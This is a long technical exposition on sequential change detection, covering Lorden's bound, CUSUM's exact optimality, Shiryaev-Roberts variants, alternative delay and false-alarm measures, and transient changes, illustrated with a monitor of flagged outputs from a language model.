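Lorden derived the lower bound differently, using an argument that Bartroff and Tartakovsky call "rather sophisticated". According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, he started from the exact optimality of Wald's sequential test. This applies to change detection because any change detector contains a hypothesis test, and Wald's theory limits how quickly such a test can reach a decision.

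To find the test, we choose a small number $\delta$, say 0.05, and track the sum of log-likelihood ratios on a healthy model. Whenever the sum falls to $\log\delta$, about $-3$, we restart it from zero. This divides the stream into cycles of about 60 outputs each. A rule with $\gamma = 10{,}000$ runs for at least $10{,}000/60 \approx 167$ cycles on average and raises its alarm in only one of them. By the same counting as before, the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.6% in at least one cycle.

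Suppose the change comes at the start of that cycle. Until the cycle ends, the rule acts as a sequential test between $f_0$ and $f_1$, and an alarm is a verdict for $f_1$. Its probability of a false positive is at most $\alpha = 0.006$. It misses the change if the sum falls to $\log\delta$ before the alarm, and by the likelihood ratio identity with the two distributions exchanged, this has a probability of at most $\beta = 0.05$. For any sequential test with these error probabilities, Wald's lower bound on the mean number of observations when $f_1$ is true is

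$$\frac{1}{I}\left[(1-\beta)\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} + \beta\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}\right] \approx \frac{4.66}{0.0843} \approx 55.$$

The test ends no later than the alarm, so the Lorden delay of any rule with $\gamma = 10{,}000$ is at least 55 outputs. If $\delta$ shrinks slowly as $\gamma$ grows, the ratio of the bracketed expression to $\log\gamma$ tends to 1, and the theorem follows.

At $\gamma = 10{,}000$, this proof gives a far stronger bound than the block argument's 15 outputs, but it depends more heavily on Lorden's definition of delay. A cycle begins at a time that depends on the data, so the proof must place the change after a particular record, which Lorden's worst case over earlier data permits. The block argument needs only a fixed change point and an average over records, so it also covers Pollak's milder measure of delay, and Lai could extend it to dependent observations.

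### What "asymptotic" means here

The formula $\log\gamma/I$ approximates the minimum delay as $\gamma\to\infty$, so the delay at a particular $\gamma$ can be lower. In the running example, CUSUM with a threshold of 5.3 had a mean time to false alarm of about 6,660 outputs and a Lorden delay of about 58, while the formula gives 104.

The table compares the formula with CUSUM's actual delay, with the threshold set to give the stated $\gamma$. The delays come from the overshoot-corrected formulas of the previous section, which are accurate here to within one or two outputs. Because CUSUM is exactly optimal, these are also the smallest possible delays.

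| Mean time to false alarm $\gamma$ (outputs) | $\log\gamma/I$ (outputs) | CUSUM's Lorden delay (outputs) | Ratio of delay to formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 109 | 62 | 0.57 |
| 1 million | 164 | 117 | 0.71 |
| 1 billion | 246 | 199 | 0.81 |
| 1 trillion | 328 | 281 | 0.86 |

The ratio approaches 1, as the theorem requires, but very slowly. It doesn't reach 0.95 until $\gamma$ is around $10^{34}$ outputs, more than any model will ever produce.

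The difference between the two delays, on the other hand, is about 47 outputs in every row. For large $\gamma$, the corrected formulas combine into

$$\text{Lorden delay} \approx \frac{\log\gamma + \log D(f_0\|f_1) - 1}{I},$$

where $D(f_0\|f_1)$ is 0.0513, as before. Its logarithm is $-2.97$, so CUSUM needs about 4 nats less than $\log\gamma$, and 4 nats take the changed model 47 outputs to supply. About 3 of them come from the fact that neighbouring starting points share nearly all their data. A healthy stream of 10,000 outputs therefore offers far fewer than 10,000 separate chances of a misleading run. The remaining nat comes from the resets after the change, which raise the sum by one nat on average.

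The formula can also underestimate the delay. If each changed observation carried 20 nats on average, $\log\gamma/I$ at $\gamma = 10{,}000$ would be less than half an observation, but no monitor can react to a change before the first changed observation arrives.

The formula is much more reliable for estimating how much delay is added by making false alarms rarer. Going from one false alarm in 10,000 outputs to one in a million adds 55 outputs to the delay by the formula and 54 by the more accurate calculation. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot the same relationship for normal data whose mean shifts by 0.75 standard deviations. The delay rises linearly with $\log\gamma$, with a slope of $1/I$. Here $I$ is 0.28 nats, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds about eight observations to the delay.

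First-order optimality is also a weak standard. A monitor that always waited 1,000 outputs longer than CUSUM would still be first-order optimal, because 1,000 becomes negligible relative to $\log\gamma/I$ as $\gamma$ grows. Xie and colleagues therefore list two stricter grades. The delay of a second-order optimal rule stays within a constant of the smallest possible delay, and for a third-order optimal rule the difference shrinks to zero. The slower monitor would be second-order optimal, since its extra delay is constant, but not third-order optimal.

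## Why CUSUM is exactly optimal, and under which conditions

Even third-order optimality only describes the limit in which false alarms become arbitrarily rare. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, removed the limit. Let $T_a$ be the time at which CUSUM with threshold $a$ raises its alarm, and write $d(T)$ for the Lorden delay of any rule $T$. For independent observations and known distributions,

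$$E_\infty[T] \ge E_\infty[T_a] \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d(T) \ge d(T_a) = E_0[T_a].$$

No rule whose false alarms are at least as rare as CUSUM's has a shorter Lorden delay. Lorden's theorem alone would allow another rule to have half CUSUM's delay at $\gamma = 10{,}000$, as long as the ratio of their delays approached 1 as $\gamma$ grew. Moustakides's theorem rules out any such advantage at every finite $\gamma$.

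With a threshold of 1.6 in the running example, CUSUM raises an alarm at the first flag, so we can calculate its performance by hand. Its mean time to false alarm is 50 outputs and its Lorden delay is 10. By the theorem, no rule with a mean time to false alarm of 50 or more has a Lorden delay below 10. For $\gamma = 50$, the formula $\log\gamma/I$ gives a delay of 46.

The theorem holds for whatever mean time to a false alarm a threshold produces, even if a different one was intended. The overcautious threshold of $\log 6{,}460$ makes CUSUM far too slow for someone who wanted a mean time of 6,460 outputs, but the mean time it actually gives is 217,000 outputs, and no rule with that mean time is faster.

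### A lower bound on every rule's delay

*Change-Point Detection for Lévy Processes* (Figueroa-López and Ólafsson, 2016) describes Moustakides's method in two steps. Moustakides first found a lower bound on each rule's delay, which CUSUM meets exactly, and then showed that no rule has a smaller bound than CUSUM.

The first step uses the betting argument from the discussion of thresholds, but with a single gambler instead of a crowd. He starts with one coin and bets everything on each output at the same fair odds. Whenever his fortune falls below one coin, a sponsor tops it up to one. This resets the logarithm of his fortune to zero, so after output $k$ he holds $e^{W_k}$ coins. Let $V_k$ be the top-up after output $k$, with the first coin counted as $V_0 = 1$. In the running example, a clean output turns one coin into 0.918, so the sponsor adds 0.082.

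Suppose that a rule $T$ has raised no alarm by output $k$ and that the change comes now. The mean number of further outputs it needs is at most $d(T)$, by the definition of the Lorden delay. Reweighting each run of outputs by its likelihood ratio turns this mean into an average over healthy data:

$$d(T) \;\ge\; E_k\big[T-k \,\big|\, X_1,\dots,X_k\big] \;=\; E_\infty\Big[\sum_{j=k}^{T-1} e^{S_j-S_k} \,\Big|\, X_1,\dots,X_k\Big].$$

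There is one such inequality for every $k$ before the alarm, and any weighted sum of them is also true. The proof uses the top-ups as weights. Multiply each inequality by $V_k$, add them up over all $k$ before the alarm, and average over healthy data. On the right, $V_k e^{S_j-S_k}$ is the amount to which the top-up $V_k$ has grown by output $j$. All the top-ups so far, with their winnings, make up the gambler's whole fortune $e^{W_j}$. Dividing by the total weight gives

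$$d(T) \;\ge\; \frac{E_\infty\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} e^{W_k}\Big]}{E_\infty\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} V_k\Big]}.$$

Both expectations assume that no change ever happens, although the ratio limits the delay after a change.

The two sides are equal for CUSUM because the weight $V_k$ is positive only when the sum is at zero, and CUSUM's mean delay from zero is exactly $d(T_a)$, wherever in the stream this happens. Every inequality with positive weight is therefore an equality. We can check this with the first-flag rule. The gambler always holds one coin until the first flag, so the numerator is the mean time to false alarm, 50. The sponsor pays one coin at the start and $4/49$ of a coin after each clean output. An average of 49 clean outputs come before the flag, so the sponsor pays 5 coins on average. The ratio is $50/5 = 10$, which is the rule's true delay.

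### The best way to spend healthy outputs

No other rule with the same mean time to false alarm makes the ratio smaller, because CUSUM has both the smallest numerator and the largest denominator. A rule with mean time $\gamma$ observes $\gamma$ healthy outputs on average before a false alarm, but its stopping condition determines how rich the gambler is during those observations. Continuing when he is rich adds a lot to the numerator, but continuing when he is poor adds little to it and brings in top-ups, which increase the denominator. The rule should therefore continue when the sum is low and stop when it is high, as CUSUM does.

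Suppose each output observed earns a fixed payment $\lambda$ and incurs a charge equal to the gambler's current fortune, $e^{W_k}$. The next value of the sum depends only on its present value and the next output, so the best decision depends only on the present value. A sum that starts higher stays at least as high on the same outputs, so continuing incurs higher charges. The best rule therefore continues below some level and stops above it, as CUSUM does. Raising $\lambda$ raises that level, so some $\lambda$ makes it equal to $a$. A competing rule with the same mean time $\gamma$ has the same mean total payment, $\lambda\gamma$, so its mean total charge can't be lower than CUSUM's. The same reasoning, applied to the fortune before each top-up, shows that no competing rule has a larger mean total of top-ups.

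It is enough to compare CUSUM with rules whose mean time to a false alarm is exactly $\gamma$. If a rule's mean time is longer, Figueroa-López and Ólafsson stop it before the first observation with a suitable probability, which reduces its mean time to $\gamma$ without increasing its Lorden delay.

### A game against nature

Ritov (1990), in *Decision Theoretic Optimality of the Cusum Procedure*, proved the theorem in another way. Yakir (1997), in *A Note on Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, describes Ritov's approach as a game. The statistician chooses a stopping rule. An opponent called nature chooses when the change happens, and may look at the observations so far to make detection as hard as possible.

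*Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) sets up the same kind of game formally. After each observation, nature looks at the record and switches to the post-change distribution with some probability. The statistician's loss is the mean delay, given that the alarm comes after the change. For any stopping rule, the largest loss nature can cause is the rule's Lorden delay, because nature can put all its probability on the worst moment and the worst record, and Lorden's definition maximises over both.

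Ritov showed that CUSUM is the best reply to one particular way of choosing the change point. The top-ups define such a strategy for nature, which switches after output $k$ with probability $\varepsilon V_k$, where $\varepsilon$ is tiny. In the running example, nature switches with probability $\varepsilon$ before the first output and about $0.08\,\varepsilon$ after a clean output that arrives when the sum is zero. It never switches while the sum is positive, because the evidence already in the sum would help CUSUM detect the change sooner.

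As $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, the mean delay against this strategy of nature's becomes the ratio in the lower bound, which CUSUM minimises. No other strategy gives CUSUM a longer mean delay, because that delay is longest when its statistic starts at zero. With a threshold of 5.3, it is about 58 outputs. Any other rule with the same mean time to false alarm has at least as long a mean delay against this strategy. Since a rule's Lorden delay is at least as long as its delay against any one strategy, no such rule has a shorter Lorden delay than CUSUM.

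The timing of a real change can depend on the data, as it does with such an opponent. For example, the strain that later breaks a machine may show up in its readings. Moustakides argues in the 2008 paper that Lorden's measure suits these cases better than measures that assume the timing is unrelated to the data.

### What each condition does

The observations must be independent, with one common distribution before the change and another after it. The current sum then contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The proof uses this property twice, to show that CUSUM's delay from zero is always the same and to reduce the choice of a stopping rule to the choice of a level. With dependent data, two records can have the same current sum but differ in how the sum is likely to behave next, so a fixed threshold on the sum may no longer be best. *Optimality of the CUSUM Procedure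 in Continuous Time* (Moustakides, 2004) runs into this problem with normal observations whose mean after the change depends on earlier data. Moustakides had extended the theorem to dependent processes in 1998, but only to a special class of them.

Exact optimality also requires that $f_0$ and $f_1$ be known. The first step of the proof uses likelihood ratios to convert post-change averages into pre-change ones, which works only if the ratios are correct. CUSUM built on a wrong $f_1$ is still a valid stopping rule with some mean time to false alarm, but the theorem then shows only that its worst-case delay is no shorter than that of the CUSUM built on the true $f_1$ with the same mean time to false alarm. Figueroa-López and Ólafsson also require that any observation possible under one distribution be possible under the other.

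CUSUM's exact optimality requires a single change that lasts until the alarm, because every term in the lower bound assumes that the changed model keeps producing changed outputs until then. Moustakides notes in the 2004 paper that if the process returns to normal after a finite time, the proof fails and CUSUM is not necessarily optimal. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) considers applications in which an alarm after the change has ended is too late to be useful. In these applications, the mean delay is a poor measure of performance, and the probability of an alarm while the change lasts matters more.

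The optimality result requires delay to be measured as Lorden did, taking the worst case over every possible change point and every record of observations before the change. Suppose an operator knows that a model can change only when its provider releases an update, and knows when the releases happen. The worst case then needs to cover only the release times. In the 2008 paper, Moustakides introduced a measure for changes restricted to known times and pointed out that a monitor that uses this knowledge might be expected to improve on CUSUM.

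Exact optimality also requires the penalty for delay to grow in proportion to the delay's length. This is reasonable for a factory that discards defective items at a steady rate. Figueroa-López and Ólafsson observe that in finance, the penalty for an undetected change may grow exponentially. If it grows fast enough relative to the rate at which evidence arrives, CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best rule. In 1998, H. Vincent Poor proved that a modified CUSUM is optimal for exponential penalties.

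The theorem accounts for false alarms only through the mean time until one occurs. The payment argument compares rules that use the same average number of healthy outputs, so $\lambda\gamma$ is the same for all of them. This proof doesn't show that CUSUM is optimal for an operator who instead limits the probability of a false alarm in each week.

Finally, the threshold must give exactly the required $\gamma$. Such a threshold exists when the log-likelihood ratio varies continuously, but with flags the mean time to a false alarm changes in jumps. For example, no threshold gives $\gamma = 100$. Any positive threshold up to 1.609 raises an alarm at the first flag, which gives $\gamma = 50$. A slightly higher threshold requires two flags with at most 18 clean outputs between them, which gives $\gamma \approx 207$ and a delay of 21.6.

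A monitor can reach 100 by tossing a biased coin whenever the sum lands exactly on 1.609 and raising the alarm on about 40% of those tosses. The Lorden delay is then about 16.5 outputs, which is the minimum for $\gamma = 100$. Tossing a coin once at the start to choose between the two thresholds would not help, because coin tosses count as part of the record and Lorden's worst case would include the toss that selects the slower threshold.

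For normal data, a very small $\gamma$ requires a negative threshold, and the monitor compares the sum with this threshold before resetting the sum. CUSUM then becomes the single-observation rule, which raises an alarm whenever one observation is extreme enough. In Siegmund's case, where the mean moves from 0 to 1, the single-observation rule is therefore exactly optimal for $\gamma$ up to about 3.2. At $\gamma = 938$, it was about five times slower than CUSUM.

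### Observations in continuous time

When a signal is recorded continuously, the standard model of its noise is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose movements over separate intervals are independent and normally distributed. The simplest change adds a constant drift to this path. Beibel (1996) extended Ritov's construction to this case in *A note on Ritov's Bayes approach to the minimax property*, and Albert Shiryaev proved that CUSUM is also minimax optimal here in *Minimax optimality of the method of cumulative sums (cusum)* (1996).

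A continuous sum reaches the threshold without overshoot, so the earlier approximations for CUSUM's delay and mean time to false alarm become exact, with no correction to the threshold. Moustakides's 2004 paper gives them in nats:

$$\text{delay: } g(a) = a + e^{-a} - 1, \qquad \text{mean time to false alarm: } h(a) = e^a - a - 1.$$

Dividing each by the rate at which evidence arrives converts it to ordinary time.

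Moustakides proved that CUSUM is also optimal for Itô processes, a wider class in which the drift after the change may vary with time and with the data already seen. The amount of evidence that arrives in an hour can then vary widely, so he measured both the delay and the time to a false alarm by accumulated divergence. If evidence arrives at a constant rate, his problem is the same as Lorden's original one. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris and Moustakides, 2013) gives another case in which CUSUM solves the original problem, a form of noise with long memory whose mean follows a suitable power of time after the change.

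In this setting a little calculus replaces the optimal-stopping argument. Let $W_T$ be the CUSUM sum at the moment when some rule $T$ raises its alarm. Moustakides shows that the rule's delay in nats is at least

$$\frac{E_\infty\big[e^{W_T} g(W_T)\big]}{E_\infty\big[e^{W_T}\big]},$$

and that a rule with the same false-alarm level as CUSUM satisfies $E_\infty[h(W_T)] = h(a)$. (For rules that let the sum grow without limit, he first caps it and then raises the cap.) Differentiation shows that, for every $w \ge 0$,

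$$e^w\big[g(w)-g(a)\big] \;\ge\; h(w)-h(a),$$

with equality only at $w = a$. If we put $W_T$ in place of $w$ and average over healthy data, the right-hand side becomes zero. The delay is therefore at least $g(a)$, which is CUSUM's own.

Figueroa-López and Ólafsson extended the theorem to Lévy processes, which have independent and stationary increments and may jump. Such models are common in finance and insurance. They divided time into steps, proved that a discrete version of CUSUM is optimal, and then let the steps shrink to zero. The discrete result is also useful in itself because it covers continuous monitoring of prices when both the change and the alarm can come only at the start of a business day.

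### How far the minimum lies below $\log\gamma/I$

For the flags at $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the smallest possible delay is about 63 outputs, below the 109 that $\log\gamma/I$ gives. The difference is smaller in Siegmund's normal case. With a threshold of 5, where $\gamma$ is about 938, the smallest possible delay is about 10.3 observations, and the formula gives $6.84/0.5 = 13.7$.

The table breaks down the evidence that the changed process must supply. By Wald's identity, this evidence equals the threshold plus the mean overshoot, minus the amount by which resets raise the sum after the change.

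| | Normal data, mean moves from 0 to 1 | Flags, rate moves from 2% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to false alarm, $\gamma$ | 938 | 10,000 |
| $\log\gamma$ (nats) | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| CUSUM threshold (nats) | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| Mean overshoot after the change (nats) | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Mean amount added by resets after the change (nats) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Evidence that the changed process supplies (nats) | 5.2 | 5.3 |
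| Smallest possible Lorden delay | 10.4 | 63 |
| $\log\gamma/I$ | 13.7 | 109 |

(The 10.4 comes from adding up the parts. Siegmund's approximation gives 10.3.)

Most of the difference in the flag example, about 3 nats, comes from the overlap between neighbouring starting points, which the sponsor's payments measure. The gambler's mean fortune at a false alarm equals the mean amount the sponsor has paid in. If the sponsor added a whole coin for every output, the total would be 10,000 coins, or 9.2 nats, but the top-ups total only about 490 coins, or 6.2 nats. In the normal case the sponsor pays in about 265 coins over 938 observations, which saves about 1.3 nats.

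Resets after the change shorten the detection delay further, because later flags don't have to make up for an unlucky start, such as a run of clean outputs from the changed model.

Overshoot lowers the threshold needed for a given $\gamma$, by about half a nat with flags, but it hardly shortens the delay, because after the change the sum also ends about half a nat above the threshold. That extra evidence must also come from the changed outputs.

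Treating $\log\gamma/I$ as a lower bound on delay can therefore make a monitor look much better than it is. At $\gamma = 10{,}000$, a monitor with a Lorden delay of 70 outputs would seem to be more than a third below the bound, even though it is about seven outputs slower than CUSUM. The same mistake is possible with any lower bound of this form published for language models.

CUSUM's own delay is a sounder benchmark, including for rules that can't use all the data. Fellouris and Moustakides use it for networks of sensors that can send only a few bits to a central monitor. Finding the best rule under this restriction is intractable, so they compare each scheme with a CUSUM that uses every observation. If the sensors send a coarsened version of each observation, the delay stays longer than the benchmark by a fixed percentage, however rare false alarms become. In the scheme they propose, each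 sensor reports only when its evidence has changed enough, and the extra delay stays bounded as $\gamma$ grows.

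## Other measures of delay and false alarms

CUSUM's optimality is useful only if Lorden's two measures describe what an operator cares about. Critics object that he measures delay under the worst possible data before the change, and that the mean time to a false alarm is a poor guide to the chance of one in a given week. Lorden also assumes that the change lasts until the monitor detects it.

### Averaging over the earlier data

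Pollak's measure, published in 1985, keeps the worst case over change points but averages over the data seen before the change:

$$\sup_{\nu\ge 0}\; E_\nu\big[T-\nu \,\big|\, T>\nu\big].$$

For each change point, Pollak's measure averages the delay over all records on which the rule has not yet raised an alarm, so it can't exceed the Lorden delay, which uses the worst of those records. For the six-flag batch rule, the worst change point by Pollak's measure is about 85 outputs into a batch, where the average delay is about 111 outputs, compared with a Lorden delay of 128.

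Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the two measures are equal for CUSUM, because its delay is longest when the change occurs at the very start, when there are no earlier data to average over. Lorden's measure can still overstate the delay of competing methods.

CUSUM is also first-order optimal by Pollak's measure. Lai's block argument gives the same lower bound on delay, $\log\gamma/I$, for Pollak's measure as for Lorden's, and CUSUM has the same delay under both.

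Polunchenko and Tartakovsky prefer Pollak's measure partly for its role in decision theory. If the timing of the change doesn't depend on the data, a rule's Pollak delay is the longest mean delay that any probability distribution for the change time can give. Pollak's measure therefore suits monitoring a model whose provider schedules updates without looking at the monitored outputs. Lorden's measure is safer against an attacker who can see those outputs and wait until a change would be slow to detect.

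### The Shiryaev-Roberts rule

The main competitor is the Shiryaev-Roberts rule, which Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed independently. It tracks the total fortune of the gamblers from the discussion of thresholds. Before each output the total grows by one new coin, and the output then multiplies it by its likelihood ratio:

$$R_n = (1+R_{n-1})\,e^{Z_n}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

The rule raises an alarm when $R_n$ reaches a threshold $A$, and it never resets $R_n$. In the running example, a long run of clean outputs brings the total to 11.25 and holds it there, because each new coin makes up for what the others lose.

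The betting argument shows that the mean time to false alarm is at least $A$. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky give the more accurate value $A/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is a number below 1 that corrects for overshoot. For the flags, $\zeta$ is about 0.58, so a threshold of about 3,900 gives Shiryaev-Roberts the same mean time to false alarm as CUSUM, 6,660 outputs. In the hand-run example, the Shiryaev-Roberts total is about 3,700 when CUSUM raises its alarm at output 55, slightly below that threshold.

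Pollak and Tartakovsky proved in *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) that this rule is exactly optimal by a different measure. For a given $\gamma$, it minimises the sum of the delays over all change points,

$$\sum_{\nu=0}^{\infty} E_\nu\big[(T-\nu)^+\big].$$

This sum divided by $\gamma$ is the mean delay from the change to the next alarm when a monitor restarts from zero after every false alarm and the change comes only after a great many of them. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky recommend this measure for computer networks, where an operator may accept many false alarms to catch an attack quickly.

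Polunchenko, Tartakovsky and Mukhopadhyay (2012), in *Nearly Optimal Change-Point Detection with an Application to Cybersecurity*, compared CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts on real network traffic containing a faint attack. Shiryaev-Roberts detected it sooner, and they concluded that it is the better "watch dog". A single attack is weak evidence for this, because either rule can easily be faster by chance on one stretch of data. The theoretical advantage can also be very small. For Brownian motion that acquires a constant drift, the mean delay in detecting a distant change at large $\gamma$ is $\log\gamma - 1.58$ nats for Shiryaev-Roberts and $\log\gamma - 1.50$ for CUSUM, with $\gamma$ also measured in nats.

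### Choosing where the total starts

By Pollak's measure, the plain Shiryaev-Roberts rule is slower than CUSUM in this Brownian case. Its delay is longest when the change comes at the start, when the total is zero. That delay is $\log\gamma - 0.58$ nats, compared with $\log\gamma - 1$ for CUSUM. If the change comes later, the total is already above zero, so the rule detects it sooner.

Pollak removed this weakness by drawing the total's starting value at random from the distribution that the total settles into on a healthy model, given that no alarm has sounded. The mean delay is then the same for every change point. He proved that this rule, now called Shiryaev-Roberts-Pollak, is third-order optimal by his measure. But the starting distribution rarely has a formula, and Polunchenko and Tartakovsky report that, for this reason, nobody used the rule in practice.

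Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky later proposed a simpler variant, SR-r, which starts the total at a fixed value $r$. The designer chooses $r$ so that the mean detection delay is about the same for a change at the start as for one in the distant future. SR-r is also third-order optimal.

The proof of third-order optimality uses the fact that a rule's Pollak delay, its largest mean delay over all change points, is at least as large as any weighted average of those delays. If each change point is weighted by the probability that the rule reaches it without a false alarm, the average is the sum above divided by $\gamma$. Shiryaev-Roberts minimizes this average, so the minimum is a lower bound on the Pollak delay of every rule. As $\gamma$ grows, the Pollak delays of SR-r and of Pollak's rule approach this bound.

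Polunchenko and Tartakovsky worked out an example in which each observation lies between 0 and 1 and follows a beta(5, 6) distribution before the change and a beta(6, 5) distribution after it. The mean moves only from 0.45 to 0.55, and $I$ is 0.2 nats. They calculated the Pollak delays of SR-r and Pollak's rule at $\gamma = 5{,}000$. The other entries in the table come from the standard approximations for large $\gamma$.

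| Rule | Pollak delay (observations) | Lorden delay (observations) |
|---|---|---|
| SR-r, starting at 11 | 27.1 | 31.5 |
| Shiryaev-Roberts-Pollak | 27.1 | 31.5 |
| CUSUM | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Shiryaev-Roberts, starting at 0 | 31.5 | 31.5 |

SR-r is about 8% faster than CUSUM by Pollak's measure and about 6% slower by Lorden's. Starting SR-r at 11 helps on average, but an unlucky healthy record can bring the total down almost to zero, and Lorden's measure is based on the worst such record. By either measure, choosing CUSUM over SR-r adds at most two or three observations to the delay here.

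The two best rules have nearly the same delay. In a second example, with $\gamma = 100$ and a larger change, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky found delays of 3.52 observations for SR-r and 3.54 for Pollak's rule.

Whether Pollak's rule is exactly optimal by his measure was an open question for more than two decades, according to *On optimality of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure for detecting a change in distribution* (2009). Polunchenko and Tartakovsky showed with a counterexample that it is not. In their example, observations are uniform between 0 and 1 before the change and have density $2x$ afterwards. For small $\gamma$, the starting value no longer matters once the first observation has arrived without an alarm. The mean delay is then the same for all later change points, and a suitable $r$ makes the delay at the start equal to it. The largest delay therefore equals the average, so SR-r reaches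 the lower bound exactly.

At $\gamma = 2$, Pollak's rule is slightly slower than SR-r, with a mean delay of 1.333 observations against 1.316. The proof covers only $\gamma$ below about 2.2, where a false alarm comes about every two observations, but this counterexample is enough to show that Pollak's rule is not optimal in general.

In their 2011 survey, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky wrote that the exactly optimal rule for the general case was still unknown, and suspected that its threshold might have to vary with time. They doubted that finding it would be worth the effort, because SR-r is already so close to the lower bound. *Minimax Optimality of Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Drift Change Detection* (2016) conjectures that SR-r is exactly optimal for Brownian motion when the set of distributions allowed for the change time is smaller than in Pollak's measure.

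### When the change time has a known distribution

Shiryaev's own formulation, from the early 1960s, gives the change time a prior distribution. At each step, if the change hasn't happened yet, it happens with probability $\rho$. The monitor can then calculate the posterior probability $p_n$ that the change has already happened, given the first $n$ outputs. The odds $O_n = p_n/(1-p_n)$ follow a simple recursion:

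$$O_n = \frac{O_{n-1}+\rho}{1-\rho}\; e^{Z_n}.$$

Shiryaev's rule raises an alarm when $p_n$ reaches a fixed level. If the level is $1-\alpha$, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$, because at every alarm the posterior probability that no change has happened is at most $\alpha$. Shiryaev proved that his rule has the smallest mean delay for its false-alarm probability. Dividing the odds by $\rho$ and letting $\rho$ shrink to zero gives the Shiryaev-Roberts recursion.

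After the change, each output adds $I$ nats to the log odds on average, and the passage of time adds another $|\log(1-\rho)|$. This gives the first-order formula

$$\text{mean delay} \approx \frac{|\log\alpha|}{I+|\log(1-\rho)|} \qquad (\alpha\to 0).$$

Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated the rule for normal data whose mean moves from 0 to 1, with $\rho = 0.01$. At a false-alarm probability of 0.0056, the mean delay was 13.9 observations, compared with 10.2 from the formula. At 0.0000056, it was 27.6, compared with 23.7. Correcting the formula for overshoot and the starting odds gives 16.6 and 30.2. These values are somewhat too high because they are calculated for a change at the start, when the delay is longest.

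The first-order formula can be much further off when changes are rare. Suppose a model changes on average once in 10,000 outputs and the operator accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm. In the running example, the formula gives a delay of 55 outputs, but the actual delay is about 115. Before the change, the odds that it has already happened are typically around one in a thousand, and it takes extra outputs after the change to overcome these low odds. The formula omits this extra delay because it becomes negligible relative to the total delay as $\alpha$ tends to zero with $\rho$ fixed.

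A strong prior creates a different problem, because the rule may raise an alarm with hardly any evidence from the data. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the probability that the change has happened by output 90 is 99%, so an operator could ignore the outputs and raise an alarm then. Suppose the change only doubles the flag rate from 2% to 4%. Each output then supplies 0.008 nats on average, while the prior adds 0.051 nats per output regardless of the data, so the alarm is only as trustworthy as the guess about $\rho$.

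### The chance of a false alarm in a given period

Without a prior, the usual false-alarm measure is the mean time to false alarm, $\gamma$, but very different rules can have the same mean. For example, a monitor could toss a coin before it starts. On heads it raises an alarm at the first flag, and on tails it runs CUSUM with a mean time to false alarm of 13,270 outputs. Its overall mean is 6,660 outputs, the same as for CUSUM with a threshold of 5.3. But the coin-tossing monitor has a 44% chance of a false alarm in the first 100 outputs, compared with about 1.5% for CUSUM with that threshold.

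Tartakovsky has therefore argued for limiting the chance of a false alarm within any window of $m$ observations:

$$\sup_{k\ge 0}\; P_\infty\big(k<T\le k+m \,\big|\, T>k\big) \le \alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest acceptable chance of a false alarm in the window, given that none has sounded before it. This requirement is stricter than a long mean time to false alarm. A rule that meets it gets through each successive window without a false alarm with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so its mean time to false alarm is at least $m(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. The coin-tossing monitor shows that a rule can have a long mean time to false alarm without meeting the requirement.

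CUSUM's defenders can reply that its false-alarm times are nearly exponential when the data are independent, so an operator can convert a limit on the probability of a false alarm within a window into a mean time to false alarm. For example, a limit of 1% per 1,000 outputs requires a mean, $\gamma$, of about 99,500 outputs.

Any rule that meets the same limit has a mean time to false alarm of at least $1{,}000\times 0.99/0.01 = 99{,}000$ outputs, so by Moustakides's theorem its Lorden delay is at least that of the CUSUM with $\gamma = 99{,}000$. Raising $\gamma$ from 99,000 to 99,500 lengthens CUSUM's delay by less than a tenth of an output. For independent data and a small $\alpha$, an operator who prefers the window limit can therefore still use CUSUM with almost no added delay.

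### Changes that end

The case for CUSUM is weaker when the change is brief. A fault may clear by itself, and a fabricated passage in generated text may last only a few words. If an alarm is useless once the change has ended, the monitor should maximise the probability of raising one before then.

Suppose the flag rate in the running example rises to 10% for only 20 outputs. CUSUM with a threshold of 5.3 takes 58 outputs on average to detect a permanent change. If its sum is zero when the temporary change begins, it has only about a 12% chance of detecting the change before it ends. The inequality used to prove Lorden's bound shows that no rule with the same mean time to false alarm, 6,660 outputs, can have more than a 33% chance at every possible change point.

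A rule designed for this length of change does slightly better than CUSUM. If the monitor raises an alarm whenever four of the last 20 outputs are flagged, it has a 13.3% chance of detecting the change. False alarms are also rarer than with CUSUM, and the mean time to a false alarm is at least 8,200 outputs. CUSUM is slightly less likely to detect short changes because it also responds to flags spread over 30 outputs or more.

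In the extreme case, only an alarm on the first changed observation counts as a detection. Moustakides proved in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test* (2014) that the single-observation rule, or Shewhart rule, is then exactly optimal, in that it maximises the worst-case detection probability. If a rule's mean time to false alarm is at least $\gamma$, then at some step its chance of a false alarm, given that it has not yet stopped, is at most $1/\gamma$. If the change comes just before that step, the earlier observations carry no information about it, so the best the rule can do is a standard test of the one new observation, which raises an alarm if the likelihood ratio is high enough. The Shewhart rule performs exactly this test at every step, so its detection probability is the same whenever the change occurs.

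Moustakides notes that the same proofs work for any change that lasts at least one observation. Shiryaev's rule and Shiryaev-Roberts, like CUSUM, are no longer optimal if the change doesn't last. *Quickest Search for a Change Point* (2018) extends the result to a process that may change many times and returns to normal after each change. The Shewhart rule is exactly optimal for such a process too.

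Even the optimal rule may detect very little. A single flag is only five times as likely after the change as before it, so no rule can have a worst-case chance above $5/\gamma$ of raising an alarm on the first changed output. At $\gamma = 6{,}660$, this limit is less than 0.1%. To reach it, the monitor would have to randomly ignore more than 99% of flags.

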